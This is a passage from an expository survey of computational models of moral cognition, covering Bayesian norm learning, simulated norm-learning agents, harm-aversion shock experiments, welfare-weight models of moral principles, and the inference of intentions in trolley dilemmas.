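| Group's share of the island | Odds that four examples give the narrow rule | Broad rule, by an unbiased Bayesian learner | Adults applying the rule to an outsider |
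|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 71% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but in every condition adults extended the rule to outsiders more often than an unbiased learner would. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a prior in favour of rules that apply to everyone. However, no single prior fits all four rows. To match the 28% in the first row, a learner would have to start out thinking the broad rule about 240 times as likely as the narrow one, but to match the 80% row, just over twice as likely is enough. Participants may have had very different priors, but if each chose the more probable rule, over a quarter must have started out favouring a universal ban on ribbons by more than 625 to 1, which is hard to believe.

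It seems more likely that many participants did not treat the four examples as a random sample. The formula assumes that the examples are drawn at random from everything the rule forbids. Someone who thinks the examples just happened to be Glerks has no reason to take that as evidence about what else the rule forbids.

Partington and colleagues repeated the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children. When the examples came from the small group, 38% of answers from seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to the other group, close to the adults' figure. Among five- and six-year-olds it was 66%, and they applied the rule about as broadly when the examples came from the large group, though they did show some sensitivity to group size when they put the rule into their own words. This is awkward for a theory of how children learn morality, because children already draw fairly subtle distinctions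 about rules at three or four. But children of that age do use sampling to infer what someone likes, so they have the statistical ability and may just not apply it to this question. *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers covering 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, found that children's inferences about norms were broadly what the evidence supported.

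### What people assume when no rule applies

Most possible acts fall under none of the rules a child learns. Mikhail's moral grammar includes a principle of natural liberty, by which anything not forbidden is allowed. Nichols argues that people could learn this principle from the way others teach them. A helpful teacher lists either what is forbidden or what is allowed, whichever is shorter. If 5 of the 100 things one can do at a swimming pool are forbidden, the sign will list those 5. If a visitor to a laboratory may enter only 2 of its 40 rooms, the guide will name those 2. So a list of prohibitions is evidence that everything else is allowed, and a list of permissions is evidence that everything else is forbidden. In learning experiments published in 2017, Nichols and the philosopher Gerald Gaus found that people tended to draw whichever of these inferences fit the kind of rule they had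 learned.

People also have to decide whether a rule holds everywhere or only locally. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) explains Nichols's answer with the example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month. When characters in films call July a summer month, she can conclude that they are all mistaken or that the claim is true in only one hemisphere, and widespread disagreement favours the second conclusion.

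Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each person has a 0.9 probability of calling an act wrong if it is wrong everywhere, and a 0.5 probability if its wrongness depends on where people live. If ten people all call it wrong, the evidence favours the universal reading by $0.9^{10}/0.5^{10}$, or about 360 to 1. If they split five to five, it favours the relative reading by about 165 to 1. In several experiments, Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use consensus to infer whether a moral claim is universally true. The inference depends on how often one expects others to be wrong. Someone who thinks the other side is corrupt or badly informed can see the same split and still believe the rule is universal.

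### Learning norms by watching what people give up

People also learn norms without seeing anyone corrected. If every passenger on a crowded train leaves the same seat empty, a newcomer will suspect a rule about that seat, because the passengers are giving up something they want. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it on simulated agents.

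Their agents move around a grid, where they gain reward by eating apples. Apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty, and parts of the grid belong to particular agents. A norm is either a prohibition (don't take apples from someone else's territory) or an obligation with a trigger and a deadline (if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it within 20 steps). A newcomer considers 68 possible norms and assumes that everyone else knows the real ones. At each step, it does the following:

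1. For each candidate norm, it calculates what an agent who wanted apples and obeyed that norm would probably do next.
2. It compares those predictions with what the other agents do.
3. It raises the probability of norms that made the observed behaviour likely and lowers the probability of the others.
4. It obeys any norm whose probability has passed a threshold, such as 95%.

The first step is a planning model, so this is inverse planning with norms in place of goals. Suppose taking an apple from someone else's land adds 1 to an agent's utility and breaking a norm subtracts 3. With the softmax from the cyclist example and β = 1, an agent leaves the apple alone with probability 0.27 if it has no norm against taking it, and 0.88 if it does. Seeing an agent leave the apple therefore multiplies a newcomer's odds that the norm exists by about 3.3, and a newcomer who starts by giving the norm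 a probability of 5% reaches 95% after seeing five agents do so. Seeing one agent take the apple would divide the odds by about six.

In the experiments, three experienced agents followed five norms, and the newcomer learned most of them within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps required by model-free methods, which learn habits by trial and error. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because their newcomer starts with an accurate model of its world and a list of candidate norms that includes the correct ones.

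The newcomer also learned many norms that did not exist. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. One cause was that agents never did some things that no norm forbade. They kept the river fairly clean, so nobody was ever seen walking about when it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that walking about then was forbidden. Another cause was that the newcomer evaluated each norm as if it were the only one, because considering every combination of 68 norms would take far too long. So when two similar norms explained the same behaviour, support for one did not reduce support for the other.

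The newcomer also missed a real obligation. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner around the grid to do it and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer gave this obligation a probability of only 0.4, because it could not distinguish an obligation that is hard to fulfil from one that does not exist. People make this distinction quite well, presumably because they can see that someone is trying.

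In another experiment, inexperienced agents replaced those that died. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when they lived for 600. Everyone could demonstrate the prohibition all the time, whereas a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps and often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which left even less for others to observe.

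### Where the candidate rules come from

Both kinds of model choose from a list of candidates that the researchers wrote. This matters especially for the size principle, which favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples. In the nursery, that rule forbids only the three acts in the examples, and it makes those examples $(8/3)^3$, or about 19, times as likely as the rule with 8 violations does. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that if every logically possible rule had the same prior, the best one would never extend beyond the examples. So the learner needs either a short list of sensible candidates or a prior that favours them, and a nativist can say that this list or prior is innate.

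An overhypothesis can supply part of the prior, but not the concepts of agent, cause and intention that the candidate rules contain. The best reply is that children use these concepts for many purposes, so having them early does not amount to having a moral grammar. This reply works less well for the concept of something being forbidden, which a child needs before "don't" can be evidence about a rule. The rules in the experiments are also very simple compared with those for self-defence, duress or negligence, where people compare what someone did with the alternatives. Statistical learning might explain those too, but the experiments do not show that it does.

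### Whether children hear the right examples

Recorded conversations between parents and children contain little explicit teaching about moral rules, and most of it is "no!" and "don't!". Nichols can accept this, because his learner needs only examples of violations. The problem is again the assumption of random sampling, because parents notice a child who throws blocks more readily than one who walks past them. If nine in ten corrections would concern acts even under the broad rule, three such corrections would favour the narrow rule by only 1.4 to 1, not 27 to 1. It would take about 31 to reach 27 to 1. Children hear a lot of corrections, so they could still learn the narrow rule, but much more slowly and only if parents hardly ever correct omissions.

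Parents do correct some failures to act, and May points out that many everyday wrongs are of this kind, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. The model can accommodate these, since one clear example of a forbidden omission rules out a purely act-based rule. But a full theory would have to explain why people end up with wide rules in some areas and narrow ones in others. May also doubts that examples from parents can account for moral change among adults. Americans of many ages and religious denominations became more accepting of gay people within a few decades. He attributes much of this to people noticing that it was inconsistent to love a gay daughter or friend and condemn others like them. This doesn't look much like inferring a rule from labelled violations.

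### Whether a learned rule feels moral

The islanders' ban on ribbons is a rule, but hardly anyone would feel guilty about breaking it. Participants only had to say what was "against the rule", so the experiments show how people infer a rule's scope, but not why they would care about it. Nichols (2002) had earlier argued that people must both know what is prohibited and respond emotionally to a violation to treat it as more than a breach of convention. He found that people judged disgusting violations, such as spitting at the table, much as they judged moral ones. Later, in *Rational Rules*, he gave rules a larger role and argued that representing something as a rule already brings some motivation to follow it.

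Evidence suggests that rules affect judgment even without much emotion. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) replaced the people in the trolley cases with teacups that a child has been told not to break. Participants still judged the switch and footbridge versions differently. They also distinguished between breaking a rule and doing something wrong all things considered, so identifying the rule is only part of reaching a verdict.

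In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes emphasises reinforcement learning instead. The brain's reward system responds when people find out that others share their opinion of a face or a piece of music, and this might be how conformity comes to feel right. Nichols replies that reinforcement alone cannot explain how children learn rules such as "respect your elders", which their parents simply tell them. May thinks that both processes contribute. For example, children hear that lying is wrong and then find that nobody minds a white lie.

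Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid the question by building a cost for violations into their agents. In their last experiment, three agents that started with no norms watched each other, tried out possible norms and gradually converged on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose, because the agents would follow any rule they believed the others followed. Nothing in their design distinguished a rule that protects someone from one that doesn't. Even small children make a similar distinction when they treat hitting as worse than wearing pyjamas to school, and they can hardly do so without considering what happens to the person who gets hit.

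## Weighing one person's welfare against another's

Outcome-based models assign a value to each person's gains and losses, multiply it by a welfare weight and add up the results. The simplest version counts lives in a trolley case, giving everyone a weight of one. To find out what weights people use, researchers have asked them to trade their own money against pain.

### The price of a stranger's pain

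*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, published in 2014 by the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The University of Oxford describes the set-up in *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*. The researchers paired 160 adults anonymously and gave everyone mildly painful electric shocks, adjusted to each person's pain threshold. One member of each pair then made at least 150 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The chooser would receive the shocks in half the choices and the stranger in the other half, but the chooser always kept the money. One choice took effect at the end, and choosers knew that their decisions would stay secret.

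The model for these choices is

$$V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

where $V$ is the value of the more painful option compared with the less painful one, $\Delta m$ is the extra money, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks, and $\kappa$ is the chooser's harm aversion, between 0 and 1. A softmax turns $V$ into a probability. In the example, $\Delta m$ is 5 and $\Delta s$ is 3. For someone with a κ of 0.5, $V$ is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so with β = 1 they take the extra shocks 73% of the time. With a κ of 0.7, $V$ is −0.6 and the figure is 35%. Each person gets one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

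Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, a pattern that researchers call hyperaltruism. The average prices were:

| | Own shock | Stranger's shock |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to prevent one | 20p | 40p |
| Demanded for adding one | 30p | 50p |

At these prices, someone offered £1.20 for three more shocks should accept if the shocks are their own and refuse if they are the stranger's.

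The equation allows only one price per shock, $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, but people demanded more money to add a shock than they paid to prevent one. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* therefore uses a fuller model that multiplies every loss, of money or comfort, by a factor λ. The two prices then differ by a factor of λ², and the averages above imply a λ of about 1.2 for one's own shocks and 1.1 for the stranger's. This model correctly predicted about 85% of choices in two studies.

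κ is not itself a welfare weight, because it depends on the units. With money in pounds, the prices imply a κ of about 0.2 for oneself and 0.3 for the stranger, but with money in pence both would be above 0.95. The ratio of the prices is more informative. Choosers treated a stranger's shock as 1.7 to 2 times as bad as their own.

The same participants could give some of their winnings to charity and gave 20% on average, so the main result doesn't show that people care more about strangers than about themselves. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017) replicated that result but also found an egoistic bias, with people less willing to suffer shocks for someone else's profit than for their own. The effect also depends on how people see the choice. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (Zhang, Ni and Li, 2025), the difference between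 self and stranger disappeared when 80 people accepted shocks to reduce a loss of money instead of to make a gain. In a second experiment, the hormone oxytocin restored the difference, apparently by making people more inclined to see the task as harming someone.

A high κ for the stranger could mean that the stranger's pain counts for more, or that money earned by hurting a stranger is worth less. Both explanations fit the equation equally well, since only the ratio matters. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, report brain-imaging evidence for the second. In the more hyperaltruistic participants, a region that responds to profit responded less when the profit came from shocking someone else, while no region's response to pain showed a similar pattern. But behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. When people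 stood to gain money, their sensitivity to money and their sensitivity to shocks both depended on who would be hurt. When they stood to lose money, only the difference in sensitivity to money remained, and hyperaltruism disappeared.

The quantities that predict these decisions also predict moral judgments. Yu and colleagues describe a task in which people rated how blameworthy someone else's choices were. Blame rose with the number of extra shocks and fell with the extra profit, and people who were themselves more averse to shocking strangers gave more weight to the shocks and less to the profit. Models of other moral concerns use the same kind of equation. Qu, Bénistant and Dreher (2022), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in moral choices and moral learning*, list models in which people weigh profit against inequality, against deceiving someone, or against guilt at disappointing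 a person who trusted them.

### Stored values and calculated values

None of these equations distinguishes the footbridge case from the side-track case. Greene explained the difference in people's judgments as the result of an emotional aversion to pushing competing with a reasoned preference for saving more lives. But the aversion also depends on reasoning, since it responds to details such as whether the bystander uses the man's body as a means, and the preference for saving more lives depends on caring whether people live.

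In 2013, Cushman and Crockett each proposed replacing emotion and reason with two kinds of learning from research on reinforcement. A model-free learner stores a value for each act in each kind of situation and adjusts it after every experience:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $Q$ is the stored value, $r$ is how well things turned out, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a child hits his brother, and the crying and scolding that follow are worth −10 to him. With α = 0.3, the value of hitting falls from 0 to −3 after the first time, −5.1 after the second, and −6.6 after the third. After that he avoids hitting without thinking about what would follow. A model-based learner instead works out where each act would lead and adds up the value of the outcomes.

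Rats show the difference between acting on an action's stored value and considering its outcome. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food, and has then eaten until it is full, will sometimes press the lever again. The stored value of pressing has not changed, even though the rat no longer wants the food. Under other conditions the rat stops pressing, as it would if it were considering the outcome.

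If both values influence a decision, the total is

$$V(\text{act}) = \omega\,V_{\text{model-based}} + (1-\omega)\,Q(\text{act})$$

where ω is the share of control that the model-based system has. Suppose ω is 0.5 and saving a net four lives is worth 4. If pushing people has a stored value of −6, pushing the man off the footbridge comes to 2 − 3 = −1. Throwing a switch has no bad history, so its stored value is 0 and the total is 2. The stored value plays the part of the added penalty that Mikhail's act trees seemed to need. It could also explain why people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, because doing nothing is not an act with a history of bad results. And it fits the finding that many people dislike even pretending to shoot someone with a fake gun, although they know that nobody will be hurt.

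### Learning to avoid harming others

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested which kind of learning people use when someone else may get hurt. In each of 272 trials, participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one coloured zone about 70% of the time and to another zone otherwise. Participants then made a second choice within the zone, which could lead to a painful shock for themselves or for a stranger.

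The rarer transitions distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it led to the yellow zone and a shock. A model-free learner now avoids A because choosing it ended badly. A model-based learner picks A again because it is still the best way to stay out of the yellow zone.

The 36 people in the analysis used both strategies. Their average ω was 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger, so they relied somewhat more on stored values when someone else was at risk. Most of the difference arose because they were quicker to abandon a first choice that had hurt the stranger than one that had hurt themselves, however unusual the route from that choice to the shock. Relying more on stored values did not give the stranger more shocks, because the researchers had designed the task so that both strategies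 led to equally many.

People may also put less effort into planning for strangers. Lockwood and colleagues doubt this, partly because participants took equally long to decide for themselves and for strangers. But Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, used a similar task with points instead of shocks, in which planning did improve the outcome. Their 92 participants planned less for another person and earned that person fewer points (624 on average, against 662 for themselves), yet they also took about equally long. Equal response times are therefore weak evidence of equal effort. Lower effort less easily explains why the difference in the shock task appeared only after a shock.

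The evidence linking model-free learning to moral judgment is mixed. Participants who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several tended to be more model-free when learning for the stranger, with a correlation of 0.37. The theory predicts this, but it also predicts that model-free learners should be especially harsh on acts that feel bad to perform, and the study found no significant relationship between the two. Model-free learning correlated instead with sensitivity to how much the victim would suffer. Lockwood and colleagues note that model-free learning responds to recent outcomes. That may explain the result, but it also means that a few hundred choices between pictures may reveal little about an aversion to pushing that people have had since childhood.

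### Moral principles as weights on other people

The shock experiments measure one weight for one anonymous stranger. Outside the laboratory, people have relatives, friends, neighbours and billions of strangers, and nobody could learn a separate weight for each. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that people learn weights for kinds of relationship instead. Person $i$'s utility is

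$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is $i$'s own welfare, $R_j$ is the welfare of another person $j$, $\gamma_i$ is how much $i$ cares about others overall, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the welfare weight that $i$ gives to $j$. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the utility recursive because it contains other people's utilities, which here consist only of their own welfare. The weights come from a second equation:

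$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

Each $f^p$ is 1 if a certain relationship holds between the two people and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i^p$ is how much that relationship matters to $i$. The model has six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (people who return one's favours) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). The term $\phi_{ij}$ covers any personal feeling for $j$ that the principles don't account for.

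Suppose a woman's weights are 0.4 for herself (so γ is 0.6), 0.25 for kin, 0.15 for her in-group, 0.1 for all people and 0.05 for each kind of reciprocity.

| Person | Principles that apply | Welfare weight α | Benefit that justifies a cost of 1 to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | Kin, in-group, all people | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| A villager she doesn't know | In-group, all people | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| A foreign stranger | All people | 0.10 | 6.7 |

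Children see only what people choose, so they have to infer the weights from those choices, as an onlooker infers goals from movements. The model is hierarchical because its learner also assumes that individuals' weights vary around a norm for their group, and infers the norm and the individual weights together. Someone who has seen several villagers favour their relatives will therefore expect the next villager to do so too.

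In a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, the learner mostly observed its own relatives and group members. It quickly learned their weights but remained unsure about the other group's. The evidence was described as "sparse" but included 500 to 2,000 observed choices, and the learner knew from the start which six principles to consider and who was related to whom.

The paper reports only simulations, but some evidence suggests that people make this sort of inference. Yu and colleagues describe experiments in which participants predicted the choices of two people in the shock task, one of whom demanded over five times as much money per shock as the other. A Bayesian model that gradually estimated each person's κ explained 87% of the variance in laboratory participants' predictions.

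### How weights change

Knowing other people's weights does not give a learner any of its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest two processes. In external alignment, learners move their weights towards those of the people they value, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \alpha_{Li} \sum_p (w_L^p - w_i^p)^2$$

where $L$ is the learner. For fixed values of $\alpha_{Li}$, the solution is a weighted average. If a girl values her mother at 1 and a neighbour at 0.2, and their weights for all people are 0.1 and 0.4, she ends up at (0.1 + 0.08)/1.2 = 0.15. Her new weights may then lead her to value more people, whose weights enter the next average. A child with a strong attachment to one parent mostly copies that parent, and a child with a weak one drifts towards the average of the group. An admired saint can pull many people's weights towards impartiality, and a demagogue can pull them the other way.

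Averaging cannot produce a concern for outsiders that nobody in the society has. That requires internal alignment, in which learners adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Suppose the woman in the table knows ten foreigners and befriends one of them. Her principles give each of the ten a weight of 0.1, but her affection raises the friend's weight to 0.6. If reciprocity plays no part, the best fit is the mean of one 0.6 and nine 0.1s, which is 0.15, so the other nine now count 50% more than before. Her weight for all people rises by 0.05 and her in-group weight falls by the same amount, so she values her brother and the villagers as much as she did before.

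In the simulations, how fast a narrow-minded society changed depended on how many people formed such attachments, and to whom. When 5% of each generation formed a new attachment to someone at random, hardly anything changed. At 25%, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When people mostly befriended those they already met often, the same change took about ten generations at 25%, and without internal alignment there was almost no change. Societies that began impartial stayed so even when everyone's new friends came from their own group, since impartial principles already cover those friends. But this apparent one-way shift toward impartiality held only for positive feelings. In other simulations, hatred of a single person was enough to narrow an individual's principles.

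Internal alignment resembles May's explanation for changing attitudes to gay people. The model does not explain why people resolve the conflict between their principles and their love for someone by widening their principles. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that the father of a gay child could instead make an exception for that child, love the child less, or live with the conflict.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim et al., 2018) applies the hierarchical approach to answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The model describes each set of people at risk by abstract features, such as age and whether they are passengers, and adds up a weight for each feature. One visitor answers too few dilemmas to estimate all the weights reliably, so the model supplements those answers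 with the weights typical of the visitor's group.

### Forbidden acts, harmless wrongs and acts nobody has performed

Welfare weights can explain why people hesitate to sacrifice relatives. With the weights in the table, the woman's brother counts for 0.5, as much as five foreign strangers together. But like a simple count of deaths, the weights produce the same result whether she pushes someone or throws a switch. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model leaves out rules of the form "do not do X", and they suggest combining it with accounts of how people learn such rules.

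The shock experiments raise a similar problem. Someone who counted a stranger's welfare at twice their own would give away far more than 20% of their winnings. Participants seem to weigh both the stranger's welfare and whether they cause the harm themselves.

Harmless wrongs are even harder to explain by weighing welfare. Many people condemn consensual sex between adult siblings even when they accept that it harmed nobody. If nobody's welfare changes, the weighted sum of those changes is zero. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow that $R$ could include goods such as purity, but if researchers can add a new good whenever people condemn something, the model no longer rules anything out. Stored values explain these judgments better because they can persist when the harm is gone, just as a rat trained to press a lever for food can keep pressing it when full. However, hardly anyone learned to disapprove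 of incest by trying it and being punished.

Few people have learned from experience that pushing someone off a footbridge is bad. Cushman proposes that people can also acquire stored values by watching others and by being told. That explains how a value could form without personal experience, but not which acts it covers. A negative value for pushing in general would also count against pushing a child on a swing, or shoving a woman out of the path of a bicycle. A value for pushing men off footbridges would be specific enough, but few people have had any chance to learn it. Cushman's account predicts that typical ways of hurting people should seem worse than odd ones, so pushing the man with one's hands should seem worse than bumping him off with one's backside. But Greene's participants thought using a pole was just as bad as using one's hands, though it isn't a typical way to hurt someone,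 so the stored value must belong to some broader category.

The category "hurting someone to get what you want" would be about right. It covers the hands, the pole and the backside, and leaves out the swing and the bicycle. But an onlooker must work out what the person was trying to do before putting an act in that category.

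## Inferring what a person intended

Two generals each order an air raid to help win a war, and both know it will kill civilians. One is trying to destroy a weapons factory and would be relieved if the nearby houses were empty. The other is trying to break the enemy's morale by killing civilians, so empty houses would defeat his purpose. They have the same goal, winning the war, and the same belief, that civilians will die. An onlooker who infers only goals and beliefs cannot tell them apart, although most people would judge them differently.

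The difference lies in the part the deaths play in each general's plan. Moral grammar represents it by placing the deaths on either the trunk or a side branch of an act tree. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) derives the difference from a model of how the person decides.

### Testing what a plan depends on

The model represents a decision as an influence diagram, which is a network of causes and effects with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the person can choose, state nodes for what happens as a result, and utility nodes for how much she values the result. In the side-track case, her choice at the switch determines which track the trolley takes, which determines whom it hits and who dies. The model also assigns a small negative utility to throwing the switch, so a person would throw it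 only if she had a reason to.

The model finds her intention in three steps:

1. **Best plan.** This is the set of choices with the highest expected utility. If she values every life equally, she throws the switch.
2. **Best foreseen outcome.** Of all the outcomes the plan could have, the model picks the one with the highest product of utility and probability. Here there is only one: the five live, and the trolley hits and kills the man.
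3. **Intended part.** This is the smallest set of nodes in that outcome whose removal from the diagram would change the best plan ("smallest" means that no member is superfluous). Anything else she foresees is a side effect.

In practice, the third step asks whether she would still throw the switch if a particular effect dropped out.

| Effect | Side track | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive | Intended: without it she would leave the switch alone | Intended, for the same reason |
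| The trolley hits the man | Side effect: she would throw the switch anyway | Intended: without the collision, the trolley would reach the five |
| The man dies | Side effect | Side effect: an injured man would stop the trolley just as well |

The second step has a technical flaw because its formula is reliable only when utilities are positive. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of killing one person and a 10% chance of killing five, and each death counts as −1. Multiplying probability by utility gives −0.9 and −0.5, so the "best" foreseen outcome is the one with five deaths.

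Ashton (2021) points out in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* that the third step is ambiguous. Removing an effect could mean either preventing it or guaranteeing it whatever she does, before asking whether she would still act. Ashton's restatement uses the first reading, and most later definitions use the second. Both readings give the answers in the table.

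### When the plan has a second step

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues invented the side-side track case to show why the whole plan matters. A trolley is heading for one person. A switch would send it onto a side track with five people, but a second switch further along would divert it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own because it aims the trolley at five people instead of one. It is fine if the person throwing it also means to throw the second, and the model infers that she does. Her inferred intention then includes both an act she has not yet performed and saving all six people.

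In the doctoral thesis *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, Kleiman-Weiner (2018) tested this case on 198 people. The side track held two or five people, and the second switch had a 0, 40, 90 or 100% chance of being broken. With five people and a 40% chance, throwing the first switch means two expected deaths, against one for doing nothing. Participants found throwing the first switch less permissible as the expected number of deaths rose. They also tended to infer that someone who threw it liked taking risks and that someone who refrained did not. They usually judged inaction more permissible than throwing the first switch, but they strongly condemned inaction when the second switch was certain to work and everyone could have been saved.

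### Inferring desires and norms at the same time

So far the person's desires have been an input to the model, but an onlooker has to infer them. Suppose Hank diverts a trolley from one stranger towards two. His action is hard to explain unless he wanted the two dead. If the one person is instead his brother, an obvious innocent explanation is that Hank puts his family first.

The onlooker therefore infers desires, norms and intentions together. The model draws a set of desires and a norm ("all lives count equally" or "loved ones count more") at random from the onlooker's prior, works out what Hank would do if he had them, and discards the draw if he did something else. It estimates the probability of each explanation from its share of the remaining draws.

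A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 5% of people in Hank's position want those on the side track dead and would always throw the switch. The other 95% wish nobody harm, and 5% of the time they choose the option that is worse by their own norm. Across both groups, 55% of people put loved ones first.

| Person on the main track | Probability that Hank wanted the two dead | Probability that he puts loved ones first |
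|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 51% | 55% |
| His brother | 9% | 92% |

The act and the number of deaths are the same in both cases, but the act is strong evidence of malice in one and weak evidence in the other. The low prior probability of malice is a graded form of the presumption of good intentions that Levine, Mikhail and Leslie found in adults and children.

The brother's presence can also make Hank's intentions look worse. If Hank diverts the trolley from two strangers towards his brother, he may be unusually impartial, or he may have wanted his brother dead.

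### From intentions to permissibility

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combine the inferred intention with the number of lives at stake:

$$P(\text{permissible}) = w\,\sigma\big(7\,(0.3 - P_{\text{harm}})\big) + (1-w)\,\sigma(0.3\,\Delta)$$

Here $P_{\text{harm}}$ is the probability that the person intended harm, given what they did, Δ is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, and σ is the logistic function. The weight $w$ is 0.8, so intention counts four times as much as lives. If Hank saves five people but kills one, and an onlooker thinks there is a 0.1 probability that he intended harm, the model predicts that 80% of people will call his act permissible. Raising that probability to 0.5 lowers the prediction to 31%.

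The model was tested on 100 people recruited online. Each track held either the agent's brother or one, two or five strangers, and at least one track always had a single person on it, which gave 11 combinations. For each combination, participants read that the agent threw the switch. They then said whether this was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track, and which norm he probably held.

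The combined model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and those of a version with three of its five main parameters correlated at 0.95. The researchers also plotted predictions based on intention alone and on lives alone, but didn't report a correlation for either, so these figures don't show how much each part contributes. Participants thought it less permissible for the agent to sacrifice his brother than a stranger to save five people. The lives-only model is clearly wrong here, because it gives the same answer in both cases. The intention-only model is harder to reject with these track layouts, because it treats diverting a trolley towards more people as evidence of bad intent, so its predictions also depend on the numbers.

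A case in Kleiman-Weiner's thesis separates the two parts better. The owner of a train company diverts a trolley from one person and some equipment worth over $20 million onto a track with five people. Participants mostly inferred that he was trying to save the equipment, and not to kill anyone. His intentions contain no harm, yet few people would say that he may kill five people to protect his property. The thesis therefore replaces the weighted average with a stricter rule, which simplifies to

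$$P(\text{permissible}) = P_{\text{help}}\,(1-P_{\text{harm}})\,\frac{1}{1+\text{gap}}$$

where $P_{\text{help}}$ is the probability that the person intended to help, and the gap is how much worse the act's expected outcome is than that of the best alternative. Because the terms are multiplied, a good score on one cannot make up for a zero on another. This is closer to double effect, which requires an act to meet all of its conditions.

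This model, which had four adjustable parameters, produced predictions that correlated with people's answers at 0.95 across three studies with 202, 198 and 245 participants. Kleiman-Weiner compared it with a rival that simply added up features of each scene, such as the number of people on each track. When both models were fitted to half of the data and tested on the other half, the intention model's correlation was 0.94 and the rival's was 0.71, although the rival had 96 parameters. These results are good evidence that people's answers about intentions, norms and permissibility are related in roughly the way the model describes. They are weaker evidence for the permissibility rule in particular, because the correlation pools all of these answers.

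None of these experiments included the loop, which raises the same problem here as for Mikhail's rules. If intending to hit the man counts as intending harm, $P_{\text{harm}}$ is close to 1. The 2015 equation then predicts that about 16% of people will accept throwing the switch, and the later rule predicts that almost nobody will, but more than half accepted it in the web study by Hauser and colleagues. If only intending to kill counts as harm, the model wrongly predicts that people will accept the loop as readily as the side track. The model probably needs to grade intended harms as well as detect them.

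### Effects that come with the means

The loop also shows that what counts as intended depends on how the diagram is drawn. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, point out that the bystander intends to hit the man but not to kill him only if the diagram has separate nodes for the collision and the death. With a single node for both, she intends his death. They suggest using a single node when someone cannot imagine the collision without the death. This rule is reasonable, but it means the definition cannot settle a dispute between people who divide up the events differently. A general who bombs houses to frighten the enemy could say that he only needed the residents to seem dead until the war was over. Hardly anyone would accept this, but if the diagram had a node for "seem dead", the definition would imply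 that he did not intend their deaths.

Criminal law can block this kind of excuse with the concept of oblique intent. Ashton discusses a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He would be just as happy if the passengers survived, so by the counterfactual test he does not intend their deaths. English law can still convict him of murder, because a jury may find intention where death was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Ashton adds oblique intent to the model by counting a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a threshold, given either the act or the outcome the person intended. The second condition covers an unreliable bomb. If it has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the bomber's plan succeeds.

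However, oblique intent cannot replace the original test for judging whether an act is permissible. The man on the side track is also virtually certain to die, so the bystander who saves the five obliquely intends that man's death. Ashton accepts that something outside the theory of intention, such as double effect, must excuse a surgeon who knowingly injures a patient to save her.

### Acting for several reasons

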